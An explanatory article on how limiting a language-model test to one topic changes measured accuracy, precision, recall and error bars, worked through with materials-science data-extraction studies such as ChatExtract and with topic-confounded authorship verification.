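# Testing language models on a single topic: why measured accuracy changes, and how to design and report such tests

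## What changes when a test is limited to one topic

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers and users judge these models largely by tests. A test, or benchmark, is a fixed set of items with a rule for marking the model's responses. An item is a single unit of scoring, which may be a question, a sentence, a document or a claim. Many well-known tests cover dozens of subjects. Others cover only one, because a hospital that wants a model to read medical abstracts learns little from an average score that includes astronomy questions. In a topic-constrained test, the items, source documents or requested answers all belong to a single subject.

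Some evaluators write single-topic tests from scratch, and others extract them from larger tests. Extracting one can be as easy as setting an option. Since March 2026, Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a public implementation of a test with 198 graduate-level science questions, has let users run only the biology, chemistry or physics questions.

The same model often scores differently on one topic than on a general test. Sometimes the difference reflects the model's ability, such as being good at history and weak at law, but it can also come from the test. The questions differ, and the evaluation pipeline may differ too. The pipeline is everything between the dataset and the score: the prompt, any supplied context, the extraction of the answer, the scoring rule and the averaging. Simple arithmetic helps a lot in telling these causes apart.

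### A general score is an average over subjects

Accuracy is the share of all items that a model gets right. On a test with several subjects, overall accuracy is a weighted sum:

overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

Here a₁ is the accuracy in the first subject and w₁ is the share of the test's items that come from that subject, and so on for all k subjects. The weights w₁ to wₖ add up to 1, and together they are the test's subject mixture.

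Suppose history supplies 40% of the items and the model gets 90% of those right, while law supplies the other 60% and the model gets 60% right. Overall accuracy is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60 = 72%. Someone who runs the same model on the history items alone will report 90%, and someone who keeps only the law will report 60%. A test with 70% history and 30% law would give 81%. Any of these could serve as the headline score, the single figure by which people quote a result, and none of them reflects a change in the model. (Two models tested on different mixtures are comparable only after re-weighting both results to a common one.)

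Real models do perform unevenly across topics. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) put 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics to 36 models and ranked the models by an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus came first overall, and also in law, software engineering and the humanities, but GPT-5.1 led in business and Grok 4 in health and in science. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. These rankings are long out of date. The best accuracy in the paper was 39%, while the *AA-Omniscience* page of Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, now lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 67%. The old rankings still show that a model's overall rank can be a poor guide to its rank in one field.

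A test limited to one subject is still a mixture of different kinds of question, in proportions that somebody chose, perhaps without noticing. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) sorted the items of 19 tests into clusters that a given model handled alike, then removed items from the over-represented clusters and scored the models again. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which is entirely biomedical. Removing items also changes which individual questions remain, so the new proportions may not account for the whole shift.

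### Four counts, and the figures made from them

Accuracy suits a quiz, where every question has an answer, but many tests require a model to find things, such as sentences that contain a measurement or articles that belong in a review. Some items in these tests are positives, for which the model should return something or answer yes. The rest are negatives, for which it should return nothing or answer no. Each response is therefore a true positive, a false positive, a true negative or a false negative.

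| | Model says yes | Model says no |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is yes | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Correct answer is no | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

"Correct" here means correct according to the reference set, the facts or records that the test-builder has accepted as true. The usual figures are ratios of these counts:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of what the model returned that is correct;
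- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of what it should have returned that it did return;
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of negatives that it wrongly returned;
- accuracy = (TP + TN) / all items;
- prevalence = (TP + FN) / all items, the share of positives.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is low when either is low.

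Precision and recall can differ widely in the same test. *LLM-AR* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested a system for predicting which founders of young companies would succeed. A language model studied past founders and wrote if-then rules, each with a probability, and a separate logic program applied the rules to new cases. The dataset contained 6,000 American founders, of whom 600 (10%) counted as successful. Averaged over twelve ways of splitting the data, precision was 59.5% and recall was 8.7%, which means the system picked very few founders but was right about most of those it picked.

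On 6,000 founders, those averages correspond to about 52 true positives and 36 false ones. F1 is 15%, whereas the plain average of precision and recall is 34%. Accuracy is 90.3%, but a program that rejected every founder would score 90.0%. Accuracy is even more misleading when positives are rarer. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that a model can be 99% accurate without detecting any of them.

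There is also a trade-off between precision and recall, so neither figure means much without the other. Chen and colleagues tuned for precision because a bad investment costs money. By moving the thresholds on one set of rules, they could reach 92% recall, but with a precision of only 12.5%.

The weights in the last section's weighted sum depend on the metric. Pooled recall weights each subject's recall by its share of the positives. Pooled precision weights each subject's precision by its share of the items the model returned, so a subject counts for more if the model returns many incorrect items in it. Pooled F1 weights each subject's F1 by its share of the combined count of positives and returned items.

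### Precision depends on how common the positives are

Write R for recall, F for the false-positive rate and π for prevalence, and take a test of N items. It has πN positives, of which the model finds RπN. It has (1 − π)N negatives, of which the model wrongly returns F(1 − π)N. Precision is the first of these results divided by the sum of both, and N cancels:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

So a model with fixed R and F has no single precision. It has one for every prevalence. The same relation is easier to use in the form of odds:

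precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × R / F

The odds that a returned item is correct equal the odds that any item is positive, multiplied by R / F, the ratio of the model's recall to its false positive rate. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the precision formula and shows that F1 also depends on prevalence. A change in prevalence can reverse the order of two models on F1 or accuracy, but not on precision, because their order on precision depends only on R / F.

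Now back to the founders. Chen and colleagues put the real rate of such successes at about 1.9%, not 10%. The published precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 0.66% (36 of 5,400). Suppose that both error rates stay as they are and only the prevalence changes. Per 6,000 founders, with rounded counts:

| | Test set, 10% successful | Real-world rate, 1.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Successful founders | 600 | 114 |
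| Correctly picked | 52 | 10 |
| Unsuccessful founders | 5,400 | 5,886 |
| Wrongly picked | 36 | 39 |
| Recall | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Precision | 59.5% | about 20% |

The 20% is calculated from the published figures; Chen and colleagues do not report it. They warn that the inflated prevalence calls for caution and that performance might not scale linearly. Yet they use linear scaling in one chart, where they compare human investors with LLM-AR by multiplying the investors' real-world precision by the ratio of 10% to 1.9%. For an investor who is right 6% of the time, that method gives 32% and the formula gives 27%, so the chart somewhat overstates the investors' precision. Applied in reverse to LLM-AR, the linear method would give 11%, about half the formula's 20%.

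The 20% estimate depends heavily on the assumption that error rates stay the same outside the test. In this dataset, a successful founder's company sold, went public or raised money at a scale of more than $500 million, and an unsuccessful founder's company raised between $100,000 and $4 million. A founder who raised $40 million appears in neither group. Real investors often meet such founders, who probably resemble the successful group more than the unsuccessful founders in the dataset do. If so, the false-positive rate outside the test is higher than 0.66% and precision is below 20%. Precision also varied widely across the twelve test splits, from 47.1% to 83.3%, which corresponds to a range of 13% to 47% at a prevalence of 1.9%.

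*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) provides a better check on the formula because it tests one detector at several prevalences. The detector is a simple rule, with no language model involved, that flags sudden moves in the price of a stock-index future as signs of an official economic announcement. The paper applies it to three pools of candidate dates and compares the flags with the official calendars. Precision was 100% on the Federal Reserve's own meeting dates, where every candidate is a real announcement; 91% on first Fridays of the month, 82% of which were real; and 18.3% on a broad run of business days, about 10% of which were real. For that last pool, the formula had predicted 17.7%, while the average of the first two results would have predicted 95.5%.

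Combining the three runs gives a precision of 41%, which doesn't match any single run. The worst pool has the most influence on this figure because it supplied 596 of the 844 flags. The counts also imply that recall fell from 90% on the Federal Reserve's dates to about 66% on the business days, so the error rates were not constant. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats the error rates of a diagnostic test as stable for practical purposes, but cautions that a change of population can shift them too. The formula predicts only the effect of prevalence, so any further gap needs another explanation.

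The same arithmetic applies to language models. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested whether models could decide which search results belonged in a systematic review, first on a balanced development set and then on 119,695 records, nearly all of them irrelevant. On the larger set, GPT-4o still found 90.4% of the relevant records and wrongly kept only 5.1% of the irrelevant ones, but its precision was 3.8%, meaning that only 3.8% of the records it kept were relevant. With the same error rates, precision would have been about 95% on a set split evenly between relevant and irrelevant records. The model can still be useful for removing most of the irrelevant records before a human reviews the rest.

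When positives are rare, a natural sample must be very large to contain enough of them, so test-builders balance the set by keeping every positive and discarding most of the negatives. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) accepts this in training but objects to it in testing because it inflates the reported precision, and recommends recomputing precision for the real prevalence. This correction reverses the practical reading of the main test results in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors of AI-generated images. The study finds that at a prevalence of 1%, a single detector has a precision of 57% and an ensemble only 13%.

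### Fewer items, wider error

Even with the same mixture and the same prevalence, two samples of questions will give two different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. For a model with accuracy a on n independent items, each marked right or wrong, the standard error and the 95% confidence interval are:

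standard error = √(a(1 − a) / n)

95% interval = a ± 1.96 × standard error

At 50% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about ±10 percentage points with 100 items and about ±5 with 400. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many items. Over many repeated samples, about 95% of intervals built this way should contain the true accuracy.

Limiting a test to one topic leaves fewer questions, which widens the confidence interval around the measured accuracy. On the full 198 questions of GPQA, Inspect Evals reports 65.2% for GPT-5.1 with a standard error of 3.4 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±7 points. A subject with a third of the questions would have an interval of more than ±11 points at the same accuracy. The public portion of AA-Omniscience contains 10% of the questions, or 600, which leaves about 14 for each of the 42 topics. Jackson and colleagues state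 that results by domain or category from that portion are unreliable.

The simple interval is too narrow on small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies. At 100 items, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails at extreme scores. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the interval has zero width, as if the model's true accuracy were certain to be 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, or a Bayesian equivalent. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 100%. They add that the sample size for a subtask is the number of items in that subtask, not in the whole benchmark.

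Related questions make measured accuracy even less precise, because ten questions about one document provide less information than ten questions about ten documents. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A test on a narrow topic may well draw on only a few documents.

The sample size for precision is the number of items the model returned, and for recall it is the number of actual positives, not the number of items in the whole test. LLM-AR's best split had a precision of 83.3% and a recall of 2.5%. That precision could come from only six picks, five of them correct.

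All of this concerns one source of uncertainty, the choice of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The intervals above are for the second kind of accuracy. "Similar" covers only the kind of question the test-builder sampled, so even a large chemistry test can't provide an error bar for accuracy on law questions.

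### What a topic limit can alter

A topic limit can change six things, alone or together:

- The items can be easier or harder than the general run, as with GPQA's chemistry questions, which NIST found particularly difficult for the 22 models it studied.
- The negatives can lie closer to the positives: Harris, Laurence and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Public Health Classification and Extraction Tasks*, tested models on restaurant reviews that all contained a word linked to stomach illness, including the reviews that described no illness.
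- The task can differ within a single subject, and in the same public-health study every open-weight model fell below 60% F1 at classifying types of contact between people but exceeded 80% at spotting stomach illness.
- The prompt and the supplied context can carry information about the subject, as in AA-Omniscience, where the instructions name the topic and category before the question arrives.
- The reference set can be less reliable in one subject than in another, which is why Harris and colleagues dropped the virology questions of MMLU, a general knowledge test, after later research into their error rate.
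- The number of items usually falls, and the interval around the score widens.

These changes can raise or lower a score, and one decision can cause two of them. For example, a model might search sentences from mixed scientific papers for measurements. If 5% of the sentences are positives, and the model has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, its precision is 49%. A test-builder then collects new sentences about one material property, roughly as in ChatExtract, a procedure for extracting such values from papers. Positives are more common in the new set, and the negatives are easier to mistake for positives. Suppose recall stays at 90%. If prevalence rises to 30% and the false-positive rate to 10%, precision rises to 79%. If prevalence rises only to 8% and the false-positive rate to 15%, precision falls to 34%.

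## Extracting one material property from scientific papers

Many measurements of materials, such as how hard an alloy is or how well a compound conducts, exist only in the text, tables and figures of journal articles. Researchers who want a database of one property must collect its values from hundreds of papers, and many researchers now use language models for this. The simplest record is a triplet of material, value and unit, such as "diamond, 443, gigapascals". Researchers test a model by comparing the records it extracts with those that people extracted by hand from the same text.

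ChatExtract, the procedure used in the last example, is an early case. Polak and Morgan (2023) first described it in March of that year in *Extracting Accurate Materials Data from Research Papers with Conversational Language Models*, and *Nature Communications* published the final version of the paper in February 2024. Their best model, an early GPT-4, is long out of date, but they give enough detail to trace where the errors came from.

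### How ChatExtract works

ChatExtract splits papers into sentences and works in two stages. In the first, the model classifies each sentence by whether it contains a value of the chosen property with its unit. Few do, even in papers selected by a keyword search, where Polak and Morgan put the ratio of relevant to irrelevant sentences at about 1 to 100.

The program adds the paper's title and the preceding sentence to each sentence that passes, because these often contain the material's name. In the second stage, the program first asks the model whether the passage gives one value or several. For a single value, the model answers separate questions about the number, the unit and the material, and may reply that any of them is missing. For several values, the model fills in a table, and the program then asks whether each value is in the text and belongs to the material listed. The program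 words these follow-up questions to suggest that the table may contain mistakes, and the model must answer yes or no. If the model answers "no" even once, the program discards the sentence. The program asks all the questions about a passage in one conversation, so that the model can see its earlier answers, and repeats the passage with each question.

The prompts name the property but don't explain it. Polak and Morgan developed them by trial and error and noticed that, "contrary to intuition", more information about the property usually made the results worse, though they give no figures. However, *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (Kamatchi Sundaram, Prusty and Batra, 2026), a review of the field, cites work in which technical context and worked examples in the prompt reduced invented answers.

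### Counting the errors

The main test used the bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists being squeezed from all sides. Polak and Morgan chose it because it is easy to confuse with other quantities. Papers that report it often also report Young's modulus and the shear modulus, which have similar names, similar values and the same units. Many also describe experiments under pressure, which is measured in those units too.

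They took sentences from hundreds of papers with bulk modulus data and labelled them by hand until they had 100 that contained values. Those 100 sentences held 179 complete triplets. In the process, they also labelled 9,164 sentences without bulk modulus data and kept the 1,912 that contained a number.

On this set, which the paper calls "constrained", GPT-4 reached 90.8% precision and 87.7% recall. With 179 triplets, that implies about 157 true positives and 16 false positives. These counts are approximate because, if the model returns one wrong triplet where the text has one right one, the error counts as a false positive but not also as a miss. The recall may therefore be based on slightly fewer than 179 triplets. Even with all 179, its 95% interval is about ±5 points, and wider if one allows for several triplets sharing a sentence.

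Dropping 7,252 sentences without numbers raised the share of sentences with data from 1.1% to 5.0%. This did not inflate precision the way balancing a test set can, because in extensive tests the model never returned a triplet from a sentence without numbers. The dropped sentences could only have added true negatives, which affect accuracy and the false-positive rate but not precision or recall.

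Precision depends heavily on how many negatives remain. If sentences with data were ten times rarer and the error rates stayed the same, the 157 correct triplets would come with about 160 false ones, and precision would be just under 50%.

### What happens without negatives

To find out what the follow-up questions contribute, Polak and Morgan ran the test again without them. GPT-4's overall precision fell from 90.8% to 42.7%, and that of GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, fell from 70.1% to 26.5%. They also report results separately for passages with one value and with several, so one can work out roughly where the false positives arose:

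| | GPT-4, full procedure | GPT-4, no follow-up | GPT-3.5, full procedure | GPT-3.5, no follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 157 | 177 | 117 | 140 |
| False positives | 16 | 238 | 50 | 388 |
| Recall | 87.7% | 98.9% | 65.4% | 78.2% |
| Precision, all passages | 90.8% | 42.7% | 70.1% | 26.5% |
| Precision, passages with data only | about 100% | 99.4% | 98.3% | 95.2% |

Without follow-up questions, GPT-4 produced about 238 false positives, and all but one came from passages that contained no bulk modulus data. In those passages, the model recorded some other number as a bulk modulus.

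If the test had contained only the 100 sentences with data, the version without follow-up questions would have scored 99% on both precision and recall, for an F1 of 99%. The full procedure, with its recall of 87.7%, could not have achieved an F1 above 93%. The test would not have revealed the fault and would have ranked the worse version first. On the real test, the full procedure has an F1 of 89% and the version without follow-up questions has 60%.

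This happens because follow-up questions can only remove records. Where nearly every record is correct, they can remove little except correct ones, and GPT-4 lost about 20 correct records this way. On the other 1,912 passages, the questions helped by removing more than 200 false records. A test built by looking up the sentences behind an existing database's entries will contain only positives, so it can't detect this kind of false record.

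A test made up entirely of sentences with data would still reveal some faults, such as the drop in recall that Polak and Morgan found in another experiment, when they started a new conversation for each question. GPT-3.5 no longer had its earlier answers as context, and it rejected more correct triplets without that connection between the questions. Recall fell from 65.4% to 54.7%, while precision stayed at 70%.

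### One extraction, three scores

The second property was the critical cooling rate of metallic glasses, which is how fast a molten alloy must cool to set as a glass instead of forming crystals. A search for "bulk metallic glass" and "critical cooling rate" returned 684 papers with 110,126 sentences. Polak and Morgan changed only the name of the property in the prompts. For the reference set, an experienced researcher recorded every critical cooling rate given as a number, however vague.

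They then scored three versions of the results. The raw version has everything. The cleaned version leaves out repeats within a paper. The standardised version keeps only entries with an exact composition and a single value.

| Version | Entries in reference set | Entries extracted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 721 | 634 | 76.9% | 63.1% |
| Cleaned | 637 | 553 | 78.1% | 64.3% |
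| Standardised | 313 | 286 | 91.9% | 84.2% |

(The raw figures don't quite reconcile. 76.9% of 634 is about 488 correct entries, which would be 68% of 721.)

The model read the papers once, and only the set of scored entries changed between the first row and the last. Standardising removed ranges such as "10–100", limits such as "<0.1", and groups such as "Zr-based metallic glasses", which ChatExtract most often got wrong. For example, it would return "10" for "10–100" or drop the "<" from "<0.1". Excluding these entries from both the extracted data and the reference set left 43% of the reference set and raised precision by 15 points and recall by 21.

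In their introduction, Polak and Morgan quote the standardised result, 91.6% precision and 83.6% recall, for what they call a full practical example of building a database. These figures are fair for someone who wants single values for exact compositions, perhaps to train a model that predicts cooling rates. The raw result is more relevant for someone who wants every mention in the literature.

The largest database in the paper has no score because no reference set existed for it. It holds 10,269 raw values that ChatExtract collected from 4,029 papers for the yield strength of high-entropy alloys, which mix several elements in similar amounts. Polak and Morgan checked that the range and distribution of the values looked physically reasonable, and confirmed that ChatExtract had extracted the lowest and highest values correctly.

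### Two hundred papers chosen at random

Ning, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much lower result for the same procedure in *Optimizing data extraction from materials science literature*. They tested twelve versions of five extraction tools on 200 papers drawn at random from 93,391 in materials science. The target was the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current in a semiconductor or insulator. Two researchers read the papers and found 220 band gap records in 37 of them and none in the other 163.

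Three of the twelve versions used ChatExtract's procedure. The best of these returned 99 records, 43 of them correct, for a precision of 43% and a recall of 20%. Its F1 of 27% was the highest of the twelve.

The 163 papers with no band gaps explain little of ChatExtract's low precision and none of its low recall in this test. They contain no positives, so adding them can't lower recall. They lowered precision only a little, because this version returned false records for just five of them. If it returned one false record for each of those five, precision on the other papers would be 46%, and if it returned three for each, precision would be 51%.

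Selecting papers by topic could still matter in a subtler way. A keyword search favours papers in which the property is central, whereas a random paper may mention a band gap once, in passing, for a material it named two pages earlier. That effect is hard to isolate here because so much else differs between the two studies:

| | Polak and Morgan | Ning and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Bulk modulus | Band gap |
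| Papers | Hundreds, all with bulk modulus data | 200 at random, 37 with band gaps |
| Model | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5, an open model with 14 billion parameters |
| Prompts | Original | Adapted to a common format for all tools |
| Text | From web markup | From PDF files |
| Records that count | Triplets complete within a short passage | All records in the text and tables |
| A wrong record in place of a right one | Lowers precision only | Lowers precision and recall |
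| Precision | 90.8% | 43% |
| Recall | 87.7% | 20% |

We can put limits on some of these. Tables held 82 of the 220 records, and ChatExtract's sentence-by-sentence procedure does not read tables. Excluding all 82 while still crediting the model with all 43 correct records raises recall only to 31%. If all 56 wrong records had taken the place of right ones, Polak and Morgan's scoring rule would drop those 56 from the recall calculation, and recall would be 26%.

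The need for context is another possible explanation, because 70 of the records depended on information in a different sentence. But the tools also did poorly on records without that difficulty. In 43 records the material and its value appeared once each, in the same sentence, and no tool found more than 25% of these records. GPT-4 had found 100% of the bulk modulus values that stood alone in their passage. Ning and colleagues found that in these easy cases the tools had usually located the data but recorded the wrong material or value, or described the material too vaguely.

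This points to the model and the matching rule. The choice of model has a large effect. On the bulk modulus test, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 lowered precision by 21 percentage points and recall by 22. LLaMA2-chat, an open model with 70 billion parameters, had a precision of 61.5% and a recall of 62.9%. In the band gap study, the version of ChatExtract that used a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a precision of 7%.

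Both studies used a strict matching rule, but Ning and colleagues also required any detail needed to identify the measurement. Their reference record for samarium nitride includes its magnetic phase and the measurement method, so an answer of only "samarium nitride" would be marked wrong. An answer of "1.45" would also be marked wrong where the paper has "about 1.45".

The PDF text may also have contributed. When Ning and colleagues ran the same version on preprints of the same 200 papers, F1 was 18% instead of 27%, but that difference is about as large as the study's error bars.

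Both studies also tested ChemDataExtractor, an older tool that uses hand-written rules and no large language model. It had 57% precision and 31% recall on the bulk modulus set, and 43% and 9% on the band gaps. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different versions and rules, and such rules don't always transfer well. Kamatchi Sundaram and colleagues describe a case in which precision fell from 90% to 66% when researchers applied rules tuned on organic materials to papers in inorganic chemistry and physics. Still, a weaker language model can't explain why this tool's recall fell by more than two thirds. The band gap test was probably harder for any tool, and the ChatExtract versions tested on it also used weaker models.

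The two recall figures also cover different things. The 87.7% applies to triplets that a reader can complete from a title and two sentences. The same bulk modulus papers also had 500 values in 58 relevant tables, which Polak and Morgan extracted by a separate procedure (91% precision, 89% recall). More generally, *Data‐Driven Materials Science for Energy‐Sustainable Applications*, another review, warns that ChatExtract and similar methods suit data in short clusters of sentences and tend to miss much of the rest.

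### The same papers with a shorter request

A cleaner comparison would use the same papers and model and change only the request. *LitXBench* (Chong and Colindres, 2026) comes close to this. Its test set has 1,426 measurements from 19 papers on alloys. In the main task, a model reads a paper and writes out the whole experiment: each material the researchers made, the steps they used to make it, its microstructure and every measurement. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, then one of Google's strongest models, scored an F1 of 71% on the measurements.

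Chong and Colindres then asked the same model for one property at a time, from the same papers:

| Property | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate strength, tension | 83% | 100% | 91% |
| Ultimate strength, compression | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Fracture strain, tension | 85% | 96% | 90% |
| Fracture strain, compression | 82% | 95% | 88% |
| Vickers hardness | 96% | 93% | 95% |

They suggest that a model with nothing else to extract "can devote its attention to extracting the measurements". This is plausible, but their appendices show two other differences between the tasks.

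One is the scoring. In the whole-experiment task, a measurement must first be of the right kind. The scoring program then compares its value and unit, followed by any "less than" or "at most" sign, the temperature and the pressure. The single-property prompt asks for a bare list of numbers in a fixed unit. The model can't get a temperature wrong if nobody asks for one. (Neither score depends on matching the value to the right material.)

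The two tasks also differ in their items. The whole-experiment prompt lists 32 kinds of measurement for an alloy, from density to melting point, and four more for the phases within it. The single-property task covers five kinds and excludes values for individual phases. These five may be easier. Chong and Colindres don't report how many measurements each kind contributes, but suppose the five together make up 30% of the total, and the model already scored 91% on them in the whole-experiment task. A score of 62% on everything else would then produce the overall 71%, and the shorter request would have made no difference.

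One could settle this by extracting only the five properties from the whole-experiment output and scoring only their numbers. This might not require new runs. In *Contributing to the Leaderboard*, Radical AI, the company behind the benchmark, asks everyone who submits a result to include the file of extracted records. It also asks for the dataset version, because corrections to the data or the scoring can make scores from different versions incomparable.

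Another experiment in the appendices is relevant to the attention explanation. Chong and Colindres gave the model a paper and all the correct values in scrambled order, and asked it only to assign the values to materials. Its overall F1 was 92%, compared with 77% when it also had to find the values. Assigning values is therefore not very hard in itself, though having to do both tasks might still make the values harder to find.

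Two other studies test the idea with fewer complications. Ghosh, Brodnik and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Reliable Ad-hoc Scientific Information Extraction*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to recreate two hand-made datasets, one on alloys and one on how elements diffuse through molten silicates such as magma. They gave the model either a short or a long list of fields to fill in. The minimum for a match was the same each time: for alloys, the formula and yield strength had to agree, and for diffusion, the element and its diffusion coefficient. The numbers of matched rows were:

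| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Alloys, no worked example | 56 | 56 |
| Alloys, one worked example | 243 | 174 |
| Alloys, paper split into chunks | 188 | 129 |
| Diffusion, no worked example | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion, one worked example | 2 | 23 |
| Diffusion, paper split into chunks | 70 | 47 |

The short list did better in three comparisons and worse in one, with two ties. The worse result, on the diffusion dataset, matters little because the model found almost none of the 2,359 rows either way. With one worked example, the short list raised recall on alloys from 20% to 28%. These results support Chong and Colindres, at least for an older model that did poorly on the task.

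In *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature*, Wang, Raj and colleagues (2025) split extraction into stages but still requested all 47 features for every material in 100 papers on one family of alloys. When OpenAI's o3-mini extracted everything in one pass, F1 was 86.9%. Extracting composition and processing first, then microstructure, then properties raised F1 only to 88.6%, and recall fell slightly. F1 rose to 95.9% when the model also had to record the basis in the text for each value. Without that record, the model lost track in later stages of what phrases such as "the FSA specimen" referred to.

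So a shorter request probably helps, but the load on the model may not be the main obstacle, and LitXBench does not show how much of its gap of 17 to 24 points comes from the request. As in the bulk modulus test, recall for the four strength and strain properties is nearly complete, and most of the errors are extra values. Papers on alloys often report several strengths and strains with the same units, and some papers misname them. Vickers hardness, which has its own test and usually its own unit, has a precision of 96%.

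### What a figure in the nineties covers

In their October 2026 review, Kamatchi Sundaram and colleagues write that some leading pipelines typically reach precision and recall "in the high-80s to mid-90s" on materials extraction tasks. They cite ChatExtract and one other work for this.

For ChatExtract, that range fits the bulk modulus sentences and, roughly, the standardised entries for metallic glasses, but not the raw entries from the same papers, where recall was 63.1%. The review also repeats ChatExtract's F1 of about 90% and, in the next sentence, mentions the 10,269 yield strengths from 4,029 papers. A reader could easily assume the score applies to that database, but nobody had a reference set for measuring the database's F1.

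When one paper summarises another, it can leave out the conditions behind a result. The review reports up to 90% precision at 96% recall for "bulk-modulus extraction" with an earlier method from Polak and Morgan's group. *Flexible, model-agnostic method for materials data extraction from text* (2024) gives those figures in its abstract for extracting sentences that contain bulk modulus data, "depending on the amount of human effort involved". Finding a sentence is easier than extracting the right material, value and unit from it, so the 96% recall is not comparable with ChatExtract's 87.7%, even though both are for bulk modulus.

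Kamatchi Sundaram and colleagues point out that most teams build their own small test sets, which makes results hard to compare, and they conclude that people still need to check the extracted data. Their survey includes much lower scores under stricter conditions. When one team used GPT-4 to read tables on polymer composites, F1 was 86% for property names but 42% when the value, unit and condition all had to match. In an older pipeline for polymer solar cells, F1 fell from 69% for records with two parts to 58% for three and 43% for four.

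Independent errors would produce a drop like this. A model that gets each of four fields right 95% of the time would get all four right in only 81% of records. But errors often cluster. Wang and colleagues found almost the same F1 whether they scored features one by one (95.9%) or in related groups (96.2%). Researchers therefore have to measure how much accuracy falls with longer records for each system.

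Errors in the reference set also limit how accurate a system can appear. Chong and Colindres compared their dataset, LitXBench, with an older hand-made dataset of alloys that includes 18 of the same 19 papers. Only 87.4% of the measured values matched, even though the comparison ignored the kind of property and the temperature. They had also used language models to check LitXBench, and found dozens of mistakes that human annotators had missed after several readings. A system that copied the older dataset perfectly would appear to get about one value in eight wrong when scored against LitXBench.

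## Identifying authors when every text has the same topic

Although narrower requests usually went with higher scores in data extraction, scores on authorship tests tend to fall when every text has the same topic. This is because a difference in topic is often a good clue that two texts have different authors.

Authorship verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author. Investigators use it to link anonymous accounts, and scholars use it on disputed works. The evidence should be style, such as word choice, sentence structure and punctuation. But people return to their favourite subjects, so two posts about beekeeping are more likely to share an author than one post about beekeeping and one about tax law. A program can therefore use topic to guess authorship without detecting style.

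### Four kinds of pair

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of texts by the same author, with both texts on the same topic, and 100 pairs by different authors, with the two texts on different topics. A program that answers "same author" whenever the topics match will score 100%. If all the texts in the test are on one topic, the program answers "same author" every time and scores 50%, no better than chance. If the same-author pairs differ in topic and the different-author pairs share one, it scores 0%.

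More generally, let s be the share of same-author pairs that have a common topic, and d the share of different-author pairs that do. The program's recall is s and its false-positive rate is d. With equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs,

accuracy = (s + 1 − d) / 2

This depends only on how the test-builder put the pairs together. There are four kinds of pair to choose from:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
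|---|---|---|
| Same author | Topic suggests the right answer | Topic misleads; tests whether the model recognises an author who changes subject |
| Different authors | Topic misleads; tests whether the model can separate people who write about the same thing | Topic suggests the right answer |

A test needs at least two kinds of text pair, because a program that always gave the same answer could score 100% on a single kind. A same-topic test uses the two kinds in the left column, and a cross-topic test uses the two in the right column. Topic doesn't help a program in either test. A test that uses only the two kinds where topic suggests the right answer can't distinguish a program that judges style well from one that only matches topics.

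Tests with the opposite design, in which every pair is misleading, show how easily topic causes errors. The Reddit test in *Assessing the Applicability of Authorship Verification Methods* (2019) has 100 problems in which same-author posts come from different forums and different-author posts share a topic. According to Wang's survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023, updated September 2026), twelve older verification methods all performed near chance under topic mismatch.

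### The same answers, four error rates

In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) built 11,167 pairs from podcast transcripts, covering all four kinds of pair. Each pair has about 200 words from one speaker and up to 20 utterances from the same speaker or another. Passages from the same episode count as having the same topic. The language models scored each pair from 0 to 100 for how likely it was that both passages came from the same speaker.

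The results are equal error rates. This is the error rate when the threshold for answering "same speaker" is set so that the model wrongly accepts the same share of different-speaker pairs as it wrongly rejects of same-speaker pairs. Guessing gives 50%, and lower is better. SentenceBERT, in the last column, is an older model that turns texts into vectors for comparison.

| Pairs in the comparison | Number | GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | SentenceBERT |
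|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic suggests the right answer | 6,369 | 9.0% | 8.7% | 16.8% |
| All from different episodes | 5,895 | 28.5% | 28.1% | 35.1% |
| All from the same episode | 5,272 | 34.5% | 32.2% | 46.0% |
| Topic misleads | 4,798 | 54.2% | 55.6% | 61.8% |

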